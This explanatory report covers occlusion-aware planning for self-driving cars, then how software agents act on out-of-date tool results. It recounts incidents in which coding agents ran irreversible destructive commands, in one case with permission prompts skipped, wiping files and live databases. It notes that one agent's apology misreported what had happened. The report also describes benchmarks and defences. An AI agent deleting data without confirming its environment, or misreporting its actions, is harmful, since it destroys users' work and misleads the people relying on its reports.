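This guards only against collisions with people who move like the phantom. Suppose the car is 20 metres from a parked van. At 17 mph, it will reach the van in 2.6 seconds. A phantom who steps out now at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 3-metre lane in 2.1 seconds, so the planner calculates that the car need not slow down. A real person who stepped out now at 0.9 metres a second would still be in the lane when the car arrived. Cruise's car relied on a similar prediction when it sped up towards the crosswalk in San Francisco.

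Planners can avoid relying on a single guess about a phantom vehicle's speed by considering a range of speeds. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) let each phantom's speed lie anywhere between zero and a set maximum, and limit the car's own speed based on where the phantoms could reach. They assume each phantom keeps a constant speed, so their model leaves out a hidden driver who accelerates towards the junction.

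### Every place a hidden person could reach

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time, starting from any possible current position and moving in any way the assumptions allow. If a person may be standing at the edge of a van and can run at up to 3 metres a second, the set after one second includes every point she could reach within 3 metres of that edge. The planner accepts a route only if the car never overlaps the set.

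The guarantee is much stronger than with one phantom. If the set includes every possible movement, the planner accounts for every collision a hidden person could cause, however unlikely that person is to appear. Many planners instead test a route by sampling possible futures, which can miss rare events. If a pedestrian steps out once in a thousand times, a sample of a hundred futures will contain no such pedestrian about 90% of the time.

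The result depends heavily on how fast and in which directions the planner assumes a hidden person can move. The blind-spot formula assumes that the person stops in the car's path. If a hidden cyclist rides at 5 metres a second straight towards a car travelling at 17 mph and doesn't brake, she covers 6.9 metres while the car stops, so the car needs a clear view of 13.3 metres instead of 6.4. If the assumed maximum speed is too low, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the car slows down more than it needs to.

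Traffic rules raise the same difficulty. Nyberg and colleagues use them to limit their reachable sets, so their guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey those rules. It is reasonable to assume that a hidden car will stay on its own side of the road. But if the rules exclude people who cross outside a crosswalk, the planner would have ignored the girl in Santa Monica, much as Uber's software gave almost no probability to a mid-block crossing in Tempe.

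### Remembering which places were empty

A planner that looks only at the current view must assume that someone could be anywhere outside it. It can often do better by remembering what it saw a moment ago. Nyberg and colleagues build on earlier work that carries the set of possible hidden road users forward in time. At each step, the software:

1. starts from every position where a road user could have been;
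2. expands this set to include everywhere those road users could have moved;
3. removes the positions that the sensors can now see to be empty.

These steps perform the belief update without probabilities, treating each position as either possible or ruled out. The third step uses the same kind of visibility map as trackers do.

Suppose the car sees that the space behind a van is empty before the van blocks its view. The nearest place from which someone could have entered unseen is 6 metres from the van's front edge. A person moving at 3 metres a second would take two seconds to reach that edge. A car at 17 mph travels 15 metres in that time, so it can pass the van without slowing down. A planner with no memory would have to slow to 12.7 mph if the edge were 4 metres ahead, which would add about 0.7 seconds over the same 15 metres, plus the time to speed up again. If the planner must allow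 for a cyclist at 6 metres a second, it can rely on the memory for only one second.

Ruling out a position completely is dangerous when the sensors can miss people. Unlike a belief filter, the set-based planner rules out a pedestrian at a visible position after a single missed detection, because Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the car's line of sight. They suggest treating a margin of the visible area as hidden, but the guarantee then holds only if the enlarged hidden area includes everyone the sensors could have missed. A margin around the edge would not cover a child whom the detector misses in the middle of a clear view.

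People can also enter the road from inside objects that the sensors detect clearly, as the girl in Santa Monica did when she got out of a car. If the road beside the queue had been empty and nobody had walked in from outside, a planner might have ruled out a pedestrian there. To avoid this error, it would have to allow for a pedestrian getting out of any stopped vehicle. Six days before the Santa Monica incident, a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car. Koopman argues that a careful driver might have slowed or moved over if someone had just parked.

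### Plans that branch on what comes into view

A reachable set shows which routes are dangerous, but a car can still use that information badly. One common design adds a safety filter to an ordinary planner. The planner ignores hidden road users, and the filter overrides it by braking hard at the last moment when the car can still stop. This can prevent a collision, but the car also brakes hard at blind spots where nobody is hiding.

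In contingency planning, the car chooses a route for the case in which nobody appears, but only if it could still switch to a safe fallback when someone does. The planner from Nyberg and colleagues makes a new five-second plan every 0.2 seconds. It evaluates many possible speed changes and keeps those that pass two tests. The "hope" test requires the car to avoid the visible vehicles if they move as predicted and nobody emerges. The "prepare" test requires that the car could still brake to a stop without entering any position that a visible or hidden road user could reach. The planner then chooses the remaining option that best combines a smooth ride with a speed close to the target.

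If no option passes, the car carries out the fallback it checked in the previous cycle. A car that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has one, because it takes a new step only if that step leaves it with another. This guarantee holds only if the reachable sets leave nothing out and the car can brake as hard as the planner assumes.

Nyberg and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of a car approaching the crest of a hill. The car's target speed is 15 metres a second, about 34 mph, and its view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15. They compared three versions of the planner, running each with an empty road beyond the crest and with a stationary vehicle there.

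| Planner | Empty road beyond the crest | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible vehicles | Stays close to the target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Adds a safety filter | Brakes hard, speeds up sharply, then meets the filter's limit again | Stops just in time |
| Contingency planning | Slows down early | Stops in time |

The blind-spot formula explains the result. With the simulation's braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at the target speed needs 25.5 metres to stop. With 15 metres of view, it can safely travel at no more than 11.3 metres per second, or about 25 mph. Nyberg and colleagues did not report travel times, but this limit would add about 2.2 seconds for every 100 metres of restricted view. The test is narrow, with a single lane, perfect sensors, a known hill and no oncoming traffic.

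Zheng and colleagues' planner handles steering as well as speed. It computes an exploration path, which gives the car a better view, and a fallback path, which keeps it safe if a hidden vehicle appears. Both begin with the same short stretch, so the car can start moving before it is clear which one it will need. The team reported better safety and shorter delays in simulations and with a one-tenth-scale robot at junctions with blocked views. Their guarantee, too, assumes that the sensors accurately detect free space within view.

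### Moving to get a better view

A car that slows down needs less distance to stop. It can also see farther through active sensing, which means choosing a movement partly for the information it will provide, such as edging forward at a junction or moving sideways to see past a van.

Moving a car slightly away from a van can let it pass safely at a higher speed, because its sensor can see a hidden child sooner. Suppose a child stands 1.5 metres beyond the corner of the van and half a metre back from the line of its side. The car's roof sensor is 1.5 metres to the other side of that line and 2 metres behind the front bumper. The child comes into view when the sensor, the corner and the child are in a straight line. By similar triangles, the sensor is then 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 4.5 metres short of the corner, so the child is 6 metres ahead of the sensor and 4 metres ahead of the bumper. If the car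 moves half a metre further from the van, the child comes into view 5.5 metres ahead of the bumper, and the safe speed rises from 12.7 to 15.5 mph.

Even with a better view, the car must still be able to stop for whatever comes into sight. Moving over may also bring it closer to another hazard. In Santa Monica, the queue was on the car's left, so moving over would have taken it closer to the kerb on its right, outside a school.

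Zheng and colleagues see drawbacks in several earlier planners of this kind. Some leave their normal path to get a better view, whereas expert human drivers usually stay on theirs at ordinary blind junctions. Another treats the hidden road user as an opponent in a game and plans for the opponent's worst move, but it handles only one opponent at a time.

### Whether full caution would bring traffic to a halt

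Under the formula, a car must slow down for pedestrians who may be hidden, but it need not stop, so it can keep moving along a city street with a blind spot every few metres. Even when someone could appear only 2 metres ahead, the formula allows a car with quick reactions to travel at 8 mph. Passing a 35-metre queue of vehicles at 12.7 mph instead of 17 mph takes 1.6 seconds longer. Passing a 100-metre school frontage at 12.7 mph instead of the 25 mph limit takes about 9 seconds longer, not counting the time spent slowing down and speeding up.

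These delays would be easy to accept at school drop-off but much harder to accept everywhere. On 3 kilometres of street lined with parked cars, the same reduction from 25 to 12.7 mph would add more than four minutes.

At some junctions, a planner that must avoid every possible hidden vehicle would leave the car stuck. Suppose the car needs three seconds to cross a road on which hidden vehicles may be travelling at 20 metres a second. It must see 60 metres along the road before it can go. If a building limits its view to 20 metres, it will wait forever. Edging forward may let it see far enough. If not, the planner has to assume that other drivers will keep to a lower speed or brake, or accept some risk.

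Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, take the last of these options. They point out that a car may be unable to move at all if it must be completely safe, and instead keep the probability of a collision below a tolerance ε. Their software simulates many drives past the blind spot, in which the car drives normally until a pedestrian appears and then brakes hard. The share of drives without a collision is its estimate Ψ of the probability of staying safe. The car may then take only actions that satisfy

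$$\frac{E[\Psi_{\text{next}}] - \Psi}{\Delta t} \ge -\eta\,\bigl(\Psi - (1 - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The left side is the expected rate of change of the safety probability over a time step Δt, and η is a constant between 0 and 1. The rule lets the risk rise while the car is well within its risk limit, but more slowly as the car gets closer to that limit. If the car exceeds the limit, it must act to reduce the risk. Wang and colleagues reported that the method kept a simulated car safe without making it overly cautious.

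This guarantee is weaker than one based on reachable sets because it depends on how often the simulated pedestrians step out. But it lets a car drive faster past an empty industrial yard than past a school at 8:30 in the morning, even if the blind spots have the same shape. The planner needs a different pedestrian probability for each place, because with one citywide average the car would drive too slowly past the yard and too fast past the school.

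The developer must also choose a tolerance small enough for an entire fleet. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's research covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver and found 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than for human drivers. If a fleet met one risky blind spot per mile over that distance and accepted a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at each, its developer could expect about 220 collisions.

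## How software agents come to act on out-of-date tool results

When a colleague changes a file that a software agent has already read, the agent's copy looks exactly as it did when it was correct. The agent therefore has no cue that its information is out of date, whereas a self-driving car can detect that a parked van is blocking its view and slow down.

### A reading with no age

Most software agents run in a loop. A program sends a language model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its next action, such as a command. The program carries out the action, adds the tool output to the end of the record and sends everything back. The text the model receives at each step is its context window, and the model usually has no other memory of the task.

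The loop adds only the results of the storage agent's own actions to its context window, so the engineer's edit to the settings file added nothing. The model received the same input as if nobody had touched the file, which is another case of state aliasing.

The model's input also doesn't show how much time passed between tool outputs unless the program prints the time beside each one. Two neighbouring outputs may be a second apart, or ten hours apart if the agent waited overnight for someone's approval. Without timestamps, the model can judge a reading's age only by how much text has followed it, which mostly reflects how much the agent has done since.

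Reading the file again adds the new contents to the end of the text, which helps, but the old contents stay further up, along with any conclusion the model drew from them, such as "disk B is unused".

The risk of acting on an out-of-date reading grows with the number of readings. Suppose an agent relies on 40 readings with an average age of half an hour, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per minute of going out of date. The probability that all 40 are still correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30%.

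Software agents come to act on a false picture in three ways. The first is an outside change, like the engineer's edit. The second is an unconfirmed action, which the agent wrongly assumes has worked. Both were among the four faults described earlier. The third is a mistaken environment, where the agent is wrong about which machine, database or folder its command will affect.

If something other than the agent has changed the system since the agent last read it, a new reading will show the change. If the agent has acted without confirming that the action worked, it needs to check the result. If the agent is mistaken about which environment it is working in, all its readings may be accurate and recent, so repeating them doesn't help unless it also checks where its command will take effect.

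### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent's command to create a folder failed. The agent proceeded as though the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

Moving files to a folder that doesn't exist can destroy them. If the folder "archive" is missing, a command to move a file there may instead rename the file "archive". Each file moved after that gets the same name and replaces the previous one, so only the last file is left.

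The explanation that the folder was never created came from the agent itself. In its apology, quoted in the discussion of anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, it wrote that the command "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. When a language model explains its actions afterwards, it writes a plausible account of the transcript, and it has no separate log of what it took to be true at the time. The apology also said that the files had gone to an unknown location. If the database's version is right, most of the files no longer existed, so the agent was still wrong about them when it apologised.

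Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent has some reason to take silence as success. Suppose 2% of such commands fail and an error message reaches the agent in 95% of those cases. By the belief update, a silent result lowers the chance of failure from 2% to about 0.1%. But if the program that relays the output is dropping error messages, the chance stays at 2%, as it did for the pedestrian behind the van. Small risks also accumulate over a long task. If an agent runs 30 commands without checking any, and each has a 98% chance of working, the chance that all 30 worked is only 55%.

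### The state file that came back

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Alexey Grigorev's first-hand account of a software agent destroying live systems. In February 2026, Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the services it manages and treats anything missing from the list as not yet created, which is the closed-world assumption described earlier. Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as his live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was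 still on the old one.

The table follows the method used for the car crashes, with the last column inferred from what the agent did and wrote.

| Stage | What happened | What the state file listed | What the agent took to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 10 p.m. | The agent starts creating services that already exist | Nothing | Nothing has been created yet |
| After Grigorev stops it | The agent looks up the duplicates in AWS and begins deleting them | The duplicates | The duplicates can go and the course platform must stay |
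| During the clean-up | Grigorev copies over his old files, and the agent unpacks them, replacing the state file | The course platform | Unrecorded |
| About 11 p.m. | The agent runs Terraform's destroy command | The course platform | The command will remove the duplicates |

Terraform's destroy command deletes whatever the state file lists. The agent said it used the command because Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That reasoning was sound while the file listed only the duplicates. Once the agent had replaced the file, the same command meant deleting the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

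Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing file did cause the duplicates, but if the agent had run the destroy command while the file was still missing, the command should have deleted only those duplicates. The command became dangerous when the agent unpacked the archive and restored the correct file. Neither Grigorev nor, apparently, the agent connected this change with the command, which depended on the file, so the agent acted on a mistaken view of an environment it had changed itself.

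Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for approval. Grigorev's timeline records that the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with him, adds that the agent was in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nobody read the list before Terraform deleted the database and the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. AWS found another copy and restored the database 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

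Grigorev blames himself for the incident. His account is more useful than most because it records the order of events and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation of them. However, he didn't notice the crucial replacement when it happened.

### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a second copy of a working project on a Windows computer. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The fullest report is Antipov's (2026) Russian article *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

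The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and these led into the live project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project and says the deletion took 103 seconds. The script had finished by the time the agent told him to stop and read because it had broken something.

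SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent treated junctions, which are a type of link, as real folders. It mistook one place for another because a path inside the mirror could refer to a file outside it. Its information was not out of date, since nobody had changed anything while it was working. Windows marks junctions as such, so a script can test for them before entering a folder.

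The losses included the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The evidence is weaker than in Grigorev's case. It comes from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post, which he had deleted by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

Agents can make the same kind of mistake with databases. Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, can rebuild a database's layout in a "shadow" database, which it wipes before each use. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a developer's live database instead of the shadow one in July 2026. Prisma reset all 22 tables, then rebuilt the layout from outdated instructions that didn't mention two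 of them, so those two disappeared completely.

Antipov concludes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The agent could also have run the same command knowing that the database was live but not that Prisma would wipe it. In another case, described by Prisma, a settings file pointed to the live database, and an agent asked to add one field ended up dropping 87 tables. That agent could have read the file correctly and still had no reason to suspect that the address in it was for the live database.

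None of these incidents is a plain case of outside change. This may be mainly because such cases go unreported, since the damage is easy to miss when an agent overwrites a colleague's edit or quotes yesterday's price. Controlled tests provide better evidence of errors caused by outside change.

### When the world changes during a task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which the agent's surroundings change while it is working. Each task includes a hidden trigger, a rule that alters the simulated world or disables a tool once some condition holds, and the agent gets no notice of the change. For tasks that have a solution, a program compares the final state of the world with a checklist.

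In one of the team's examples, an agent must send insulin to a clinic. After the delivery vehicle has set off, an emergency order moves the clinic's closing time from 5 p.m. to noon and the end of the delivery window from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. The agent can find this out by looking up the clinic's opening hours. It must then set up a new shipment with a faster vehicle and a direct route.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model completed in a single attempt, averaged over three runs. When a task has no solution, the agent must recognise this and tell the user.

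| Model | One correction needed | Two or three new steps | Cascading problems | No solution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29.1 | 19.9 | 14.1 | 64.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Claude 4.6 Opus had the highest overall score of the models tested. Even the best model failed all eight attempts on more than half of the tasks. Some of these failures have nothing to do with change, because the tasks are hard even when nothing changes. When Hui and colleagues removed the triggers, all four models they retested scored higher, and the models' ranking shifted considerably. An agent's score in a static test is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope when something changes.

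Comparing successful and failed runs, the team found three recurring patterns:

- Stale-state execution: the agent continues with its old plan, for example by retrying a route that has since closed. Hui and colleagues call this a dominant failure but don't give its share.
- Misdiagnosis: the agent notices that something has failed but picks the wrong cause, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault.
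- Missing verification: the agent adjusts its plan, sees one step succeed and stops. In one run, it moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether they covered the whole demand.

Stale-state execution is the same mistake the storage agent made, except that here the tool often returns an error and the agent still doesn't check the state again. Missing verification means that the agent doesn't confirm an action. In misdiagnosis, the agent misidentifies the cause of a failure, so an error message alone may not be enough to correct it. An agent that blames a typing mistake will fix the typing and keep its other false beliefs.

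STT-Agent-4B is a small model that the team trained on recordings of successful runs. Before training, another model edited the recordings so that the agent diagnosed each failure, reread the state and verified the result. Training raised the small model's overall score from 10.6% to 27.2%. Most of that gain came from training on such tasks rather than from the editing, which raised the score only from 23.1% to 25.1%. But the editing also cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3, so rereading the state at the right moment saved more steps than it added. According to the paper's abstract, the small model outperforms frontier models, but eight of the models in the paper's own results scored higher.

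### Calling commands by their old names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly an agent stops relying on a fact that is no longer true. The agent works through five tasks in a row using 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_3d8a", and must find out what each tool does by trying it. In the drift condition, seven of the names are swapped around between one task and the next, so a name that used to call a file-reading tool might now call one that tests a network connection.

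The researchers counted stale calls, in which the agent uses an old name for a function that has moved. Some are unavoidable, because the agent can discover a change only by trying an old name. The models they compare in their discussion averaged between 0.93 and 3.67 stale calls per task.

| Model | Stale calls per task | Episodes completed, fixed names | Episodes completed, moving names |
|---|---|---|---|
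| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 55% | 25% |

A low count of stale calls can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash made none, but it also completed no episodes, nearly always because it ended them early. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the only model in the table that had both few stale calls and a high completion rate.

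The better models recovered from the changes, but they wasted calls. Suppose the agent calls the old name of its file reader and gets a network test instead. Its notes list the network test under a different name. Some other function must now have that name, so it is the natural one to try next. By repeating this step, the agent eventually reaches the file reader. With seven names changing places, this takes at most six extra calls if the agent's notes are complete and current. Trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average.

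The agents generally didn't use this method. Over a successful episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 152 actions with moving names and 81 with fixed ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 194 and 116. By the researchers' formula, tracing the chain would add about 17 actions over the four changes in an episode. The comparison is slightly unfair, because both models had identified only about three quarters of the tools before the first change. But it fits the misdiagnosis that Hui and colleagues found, in that the agents noticed the unexpected result without working out what it implied.

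In another condition, valid calls timed out 15% of the time, so the right response was to retry. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of timeouts, while the small model GPT-OSS 20B never did. When Toh and colleagues combined timeouts, moving names and a limit on the number of actions, an agent could no longer tell from a single failure whether to retry or to revise its beliefs. Under these combined conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.32 stale calls per task and completed no episodes.

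The paper's headline figure, a fall in the average completion rate from 93% to 3%, overstates the effect of change. Replacing the tools' ordinary names with meaningless ones lowers the rate to 32%, and moving the names lowers it further to 23%. The benchmark's tools also only look things up, so a stale call wastes a step but does no harm. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would be more careful with a command that deletes something.

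### Carrying on after an action that did nothing

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) tests whether agents notice that their last action had no effect. In one example, an agent has to send messages about passwords to several colleagues. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the page still shows Mike's conversation. The agent types Mark's message anyway and sends Mark's password to Mike.

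Failures like this are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path each time it runs. The researchers therefore ran agents until such a moment occurred, then saved the model's full input (the instructions, the history and the latest page). They gave this same input to different models and asked for the next action. The language model o4-mini then judged whether each action took account of what the page showed.

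When the page hadn't changed as expected, the share of clearly unfounded actions ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two versions of Llama, even though every model's input included evidence of the page's actual state. In the household simulation described earlier, a model's wrong belief likewise persisted after an observation contradicted it.

These percentages don't show how often agents make the mistake in normal use, since the researchers looked for moments that tend to cause it. The judge agreed with human reviewers on about three quarters of 160 cases sampled from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little.

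### Whether models can tell how much time has passed

An agent that knew how old each tool result was could at least suspect that the oldest were out of date. Hui and colleagues list several benchmarks that involve time. Timely-Eval requires models to plan and act under real time limits, Gaia2 includes information that becomes obsolete during a task, and Real-Time Reasoning Gym measures how sensitive models are to the passage of real time. By their account, these benchmarks mainly judge how promptly a model responds. That is a different skill from estimating how long ago a file was read and whether it has had time to change.

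In *STT-Arena*, models did comparatively well when a booking window expired and comparatively badly when a change reordered their priorities or closed a route. An expired window is a simple deadline that the tools can report, so this suggests that models can handle time when it appears in the text. *STT-Arena* doesn't directly test whether they can sense time passing.

*ScrambleToolBench* supports this reading. In one condition, certain commands start a countdown of ten actions, and every tool output shows how many remain. When the countdown ends, the intermediate values the agent has collected become invalid. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 70% of episodes with the countdown and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 80%, while both completed 100% without it. Because the agents could see the countdown, their failures probably came from using too many actions.

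Printing the time beside every tool output would be easy, but an agent can't tell from a result's age alone whether it is out of date. The agent also needs some idea of how quickly each fact tends to change. For a shared file, a version check may be simpler, because it rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it.

### Whether newer models do better

Successive versions of the same model give the fairest comparison, although each benchmark covers only a few.

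| Route and measure | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside change: tasks completed in *STT-Arena* | GLM-5: 24.2% | GLM-5.1: 27.3% |
| Outside change: tasks completed in *STT-Arena* | DeepSeek-V3.2: 32.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 26.3% |
| Outside change: episodes completed with moving names | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 35% | Claude Sonnet 5: 100% |
| Outside change: stale calls per task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.38 | Claude Sonnet 5: 2.33 |
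| Unconfirmed action: unfounded next actions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 39.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 20.5% |
| Unconfirmed action: unfounded next actions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 46.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 26.9% |
| Unconfirmed action: unfounded next actions | Llama 3.1 70B: 56.4% | Llama 3.3 70B: 56.4% |

The models improved most clearly at noticing that an action has failed. Two of the three model families cut their error rates on this by more than 40%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may be much lower.

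For outside changes, the newer Claude model was much better at recovering but hardly better at avoiding stale calls. Recovery is good enough when a mistake wastes one step, but it would not have helped the developer whose agent detected its mistake only after its script had deleted 55,550 files. The *STT-Arena* results are mixed, and DeepSeek's newer model did worse than its predecessor.

None of the three benchmarks measures how often an agent mistakes one environment for another, so the evidence for this kind of error comes from incidents. The problem persists in Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any Opus model in these tests and reset the live database in July 2026. It also wiped a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Incident reports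 can't show whether such errors are becoming rarer per task, because nobody counts the tasks that go well. More capable agents may also get more permissions and less supervision, so the damage could grow even as the error rate falls.

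## Refreshing tool results and checking again before acting

An agent can estimate how likely its readings are to be out of date, even though it can't see which ones are. Suppose colleagues change a file at random moments, on average once every 20 minutes. The probability that a five-minute-old reading of the file is still correct is e^(−5/20), or about 0.78. If the agent relies on five such readings from sources that change independently, the probability that all five are correct is about 0.29.

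### When to read again

Another reading is worthwhile when the chance that the source has changed, multiplied by the cost of acting on a wrong reading, exceeds the cost of reading. For a reading of age t and a source that changes every τ minutes on average, the rule is

$$\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) L > c$$

L is the cost of the error and c is the cost of reading again. The values in the table are for c equal to one cent and a source that changes every 20 minutes.

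| Cost of acting on a wrong reading | Age at which reading again pays |
|---|---|
| 2 cents, for a wasted step | 14 minutes |
| $1, for a minute or two of a colleague's time | 12 seconds |
| $10,000, for a wiped backup disk | About a thousandth of a second |

An agent should therefore check again before any destructive action, no matter how recently it last checked. The storage agent in the opening example should have reread the settings file immediately before wiping disk B, even if it had read the file ten seconds earlier.

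The rule counts only changes that would alter the agent's decision. A log file may change every second without affecting the agent's plans. If a source keeps an edit history, the agent can estimate τ from it. For example, twelve relevant edits in four hours average one every 20 minutes. But people tend to edit in bursts, so an average over a whole week understates the risk on a busy afternoon.

### Repairing the agent's context

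A new reading doesn't remove the old one from the context window. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) presents Concord, a system that corrects the old reading.

In one example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads a settings file that grants free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because its context still contains the old threshold.

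Concord records the source, version and line range behind each tool output. When a source changes, it finds the outputs that overlap with the changed lines. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the agent's context, for example changing 100 to 50. If the change is large, it removes the old output and tells the agent to read the source again.

The researchers tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from several documents. Before each run, they replaced one or more sentences that the answer depended on with plausible false ones. As soon as the agent had read a false sentence, they restored the original, so the agent was left with false information even though the files were now correct.

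| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5: correct out of 40 | GLM 5.2: correct out of 40 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: correct out of 40 | Tokens used, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| A warning that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| A list of the changed lines, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
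| A repaired context (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| No false sentences at any point | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

The models may have learned some of the answers during training, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. This could explain some of the successes in the first row.

Liu and colleagues also examined GLM 5.2's runs step by step. The model answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after the warning, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. The warning thus worked mainly by getting the model to reread, although the model may have reread more often on easier questions.

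Showing the changed lines was less reliable than repairing the context and used almost twice as many tokens. GLM 5.2 still gave nine wrong answers after being made to view the correction.

The token counts leave out some of the computation that repair requires. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that agent programs normally add text only at the end of the context, which lets the model reuse its earlier computation. After Concord edits a passage in the middle, the model has to process everything from that point again.

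The test covered only local files, and the true failure rate could still be several per cent despite a perfect score on 40 questions. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would have missed the engineer's change to the backup settings if she had used an ordinary text editor. Watching the file system would catch such edits, while a remote database would need regular polling or a notification service.

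Concord also leaves the agent's own conclusions alone, so a line such as "disk B is unused" would stay in the storage agent's plan.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even a reading taken just before an action leaves a check-to-use gap, the time between checking a fact and acting on it. The source can change while the model processes the reading and writes its next command. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.77 seconds between the tool call that checks and the one that acts.

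A file that changes every 20 minutes on average has about a 22% chance of changing within five minutes of being read, and about a 0.15% chance of changing within 1.77 seconds. An agent that rereads the file 1.77 seconds before acting, instead of relying on a five-minute-old reading, therefore removes more than 99% of the risk. Over 10,000 such actions, it would still act on an outdated reading about 15 times.

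These figures are calculated as if changes came at random moments. In practice, a single alert may set two agents to work on the same service at once, and someone trying to mislead an agent may time a change to fall in the gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this risk in agents that operate web browsers. The page can change while the model is selecting what to click, and the browser has no command that checks the page and clicks in one step. Checking just before the click reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

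In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing matters. They ran 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. During each operation, a second program changed the data, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the operation unsafe.

When the researchers made the change happen between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of trials had unsafe writes with or without the check, which was every trial with a harmful change. When changes came at random, at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe, whereas unchecked writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts under one heavy workload. The check worked well against random changes because a program ran it less than a thousandth of a second before the write. A language model would have left a much longer gap between the two.

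One way to shorten the gap between a check and an action is to combine them into a single tool, which removes the model's reasoning step between them. Lilienthal and Hong tested this as part of TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In 56 of the tasks, an early step reads something and a later step relies on it staying the same.

They combined fused tools with two other defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 14% of the agent's vulnerable sequences. It judged the pairs from the tools' descriptions, without considering the user's request.

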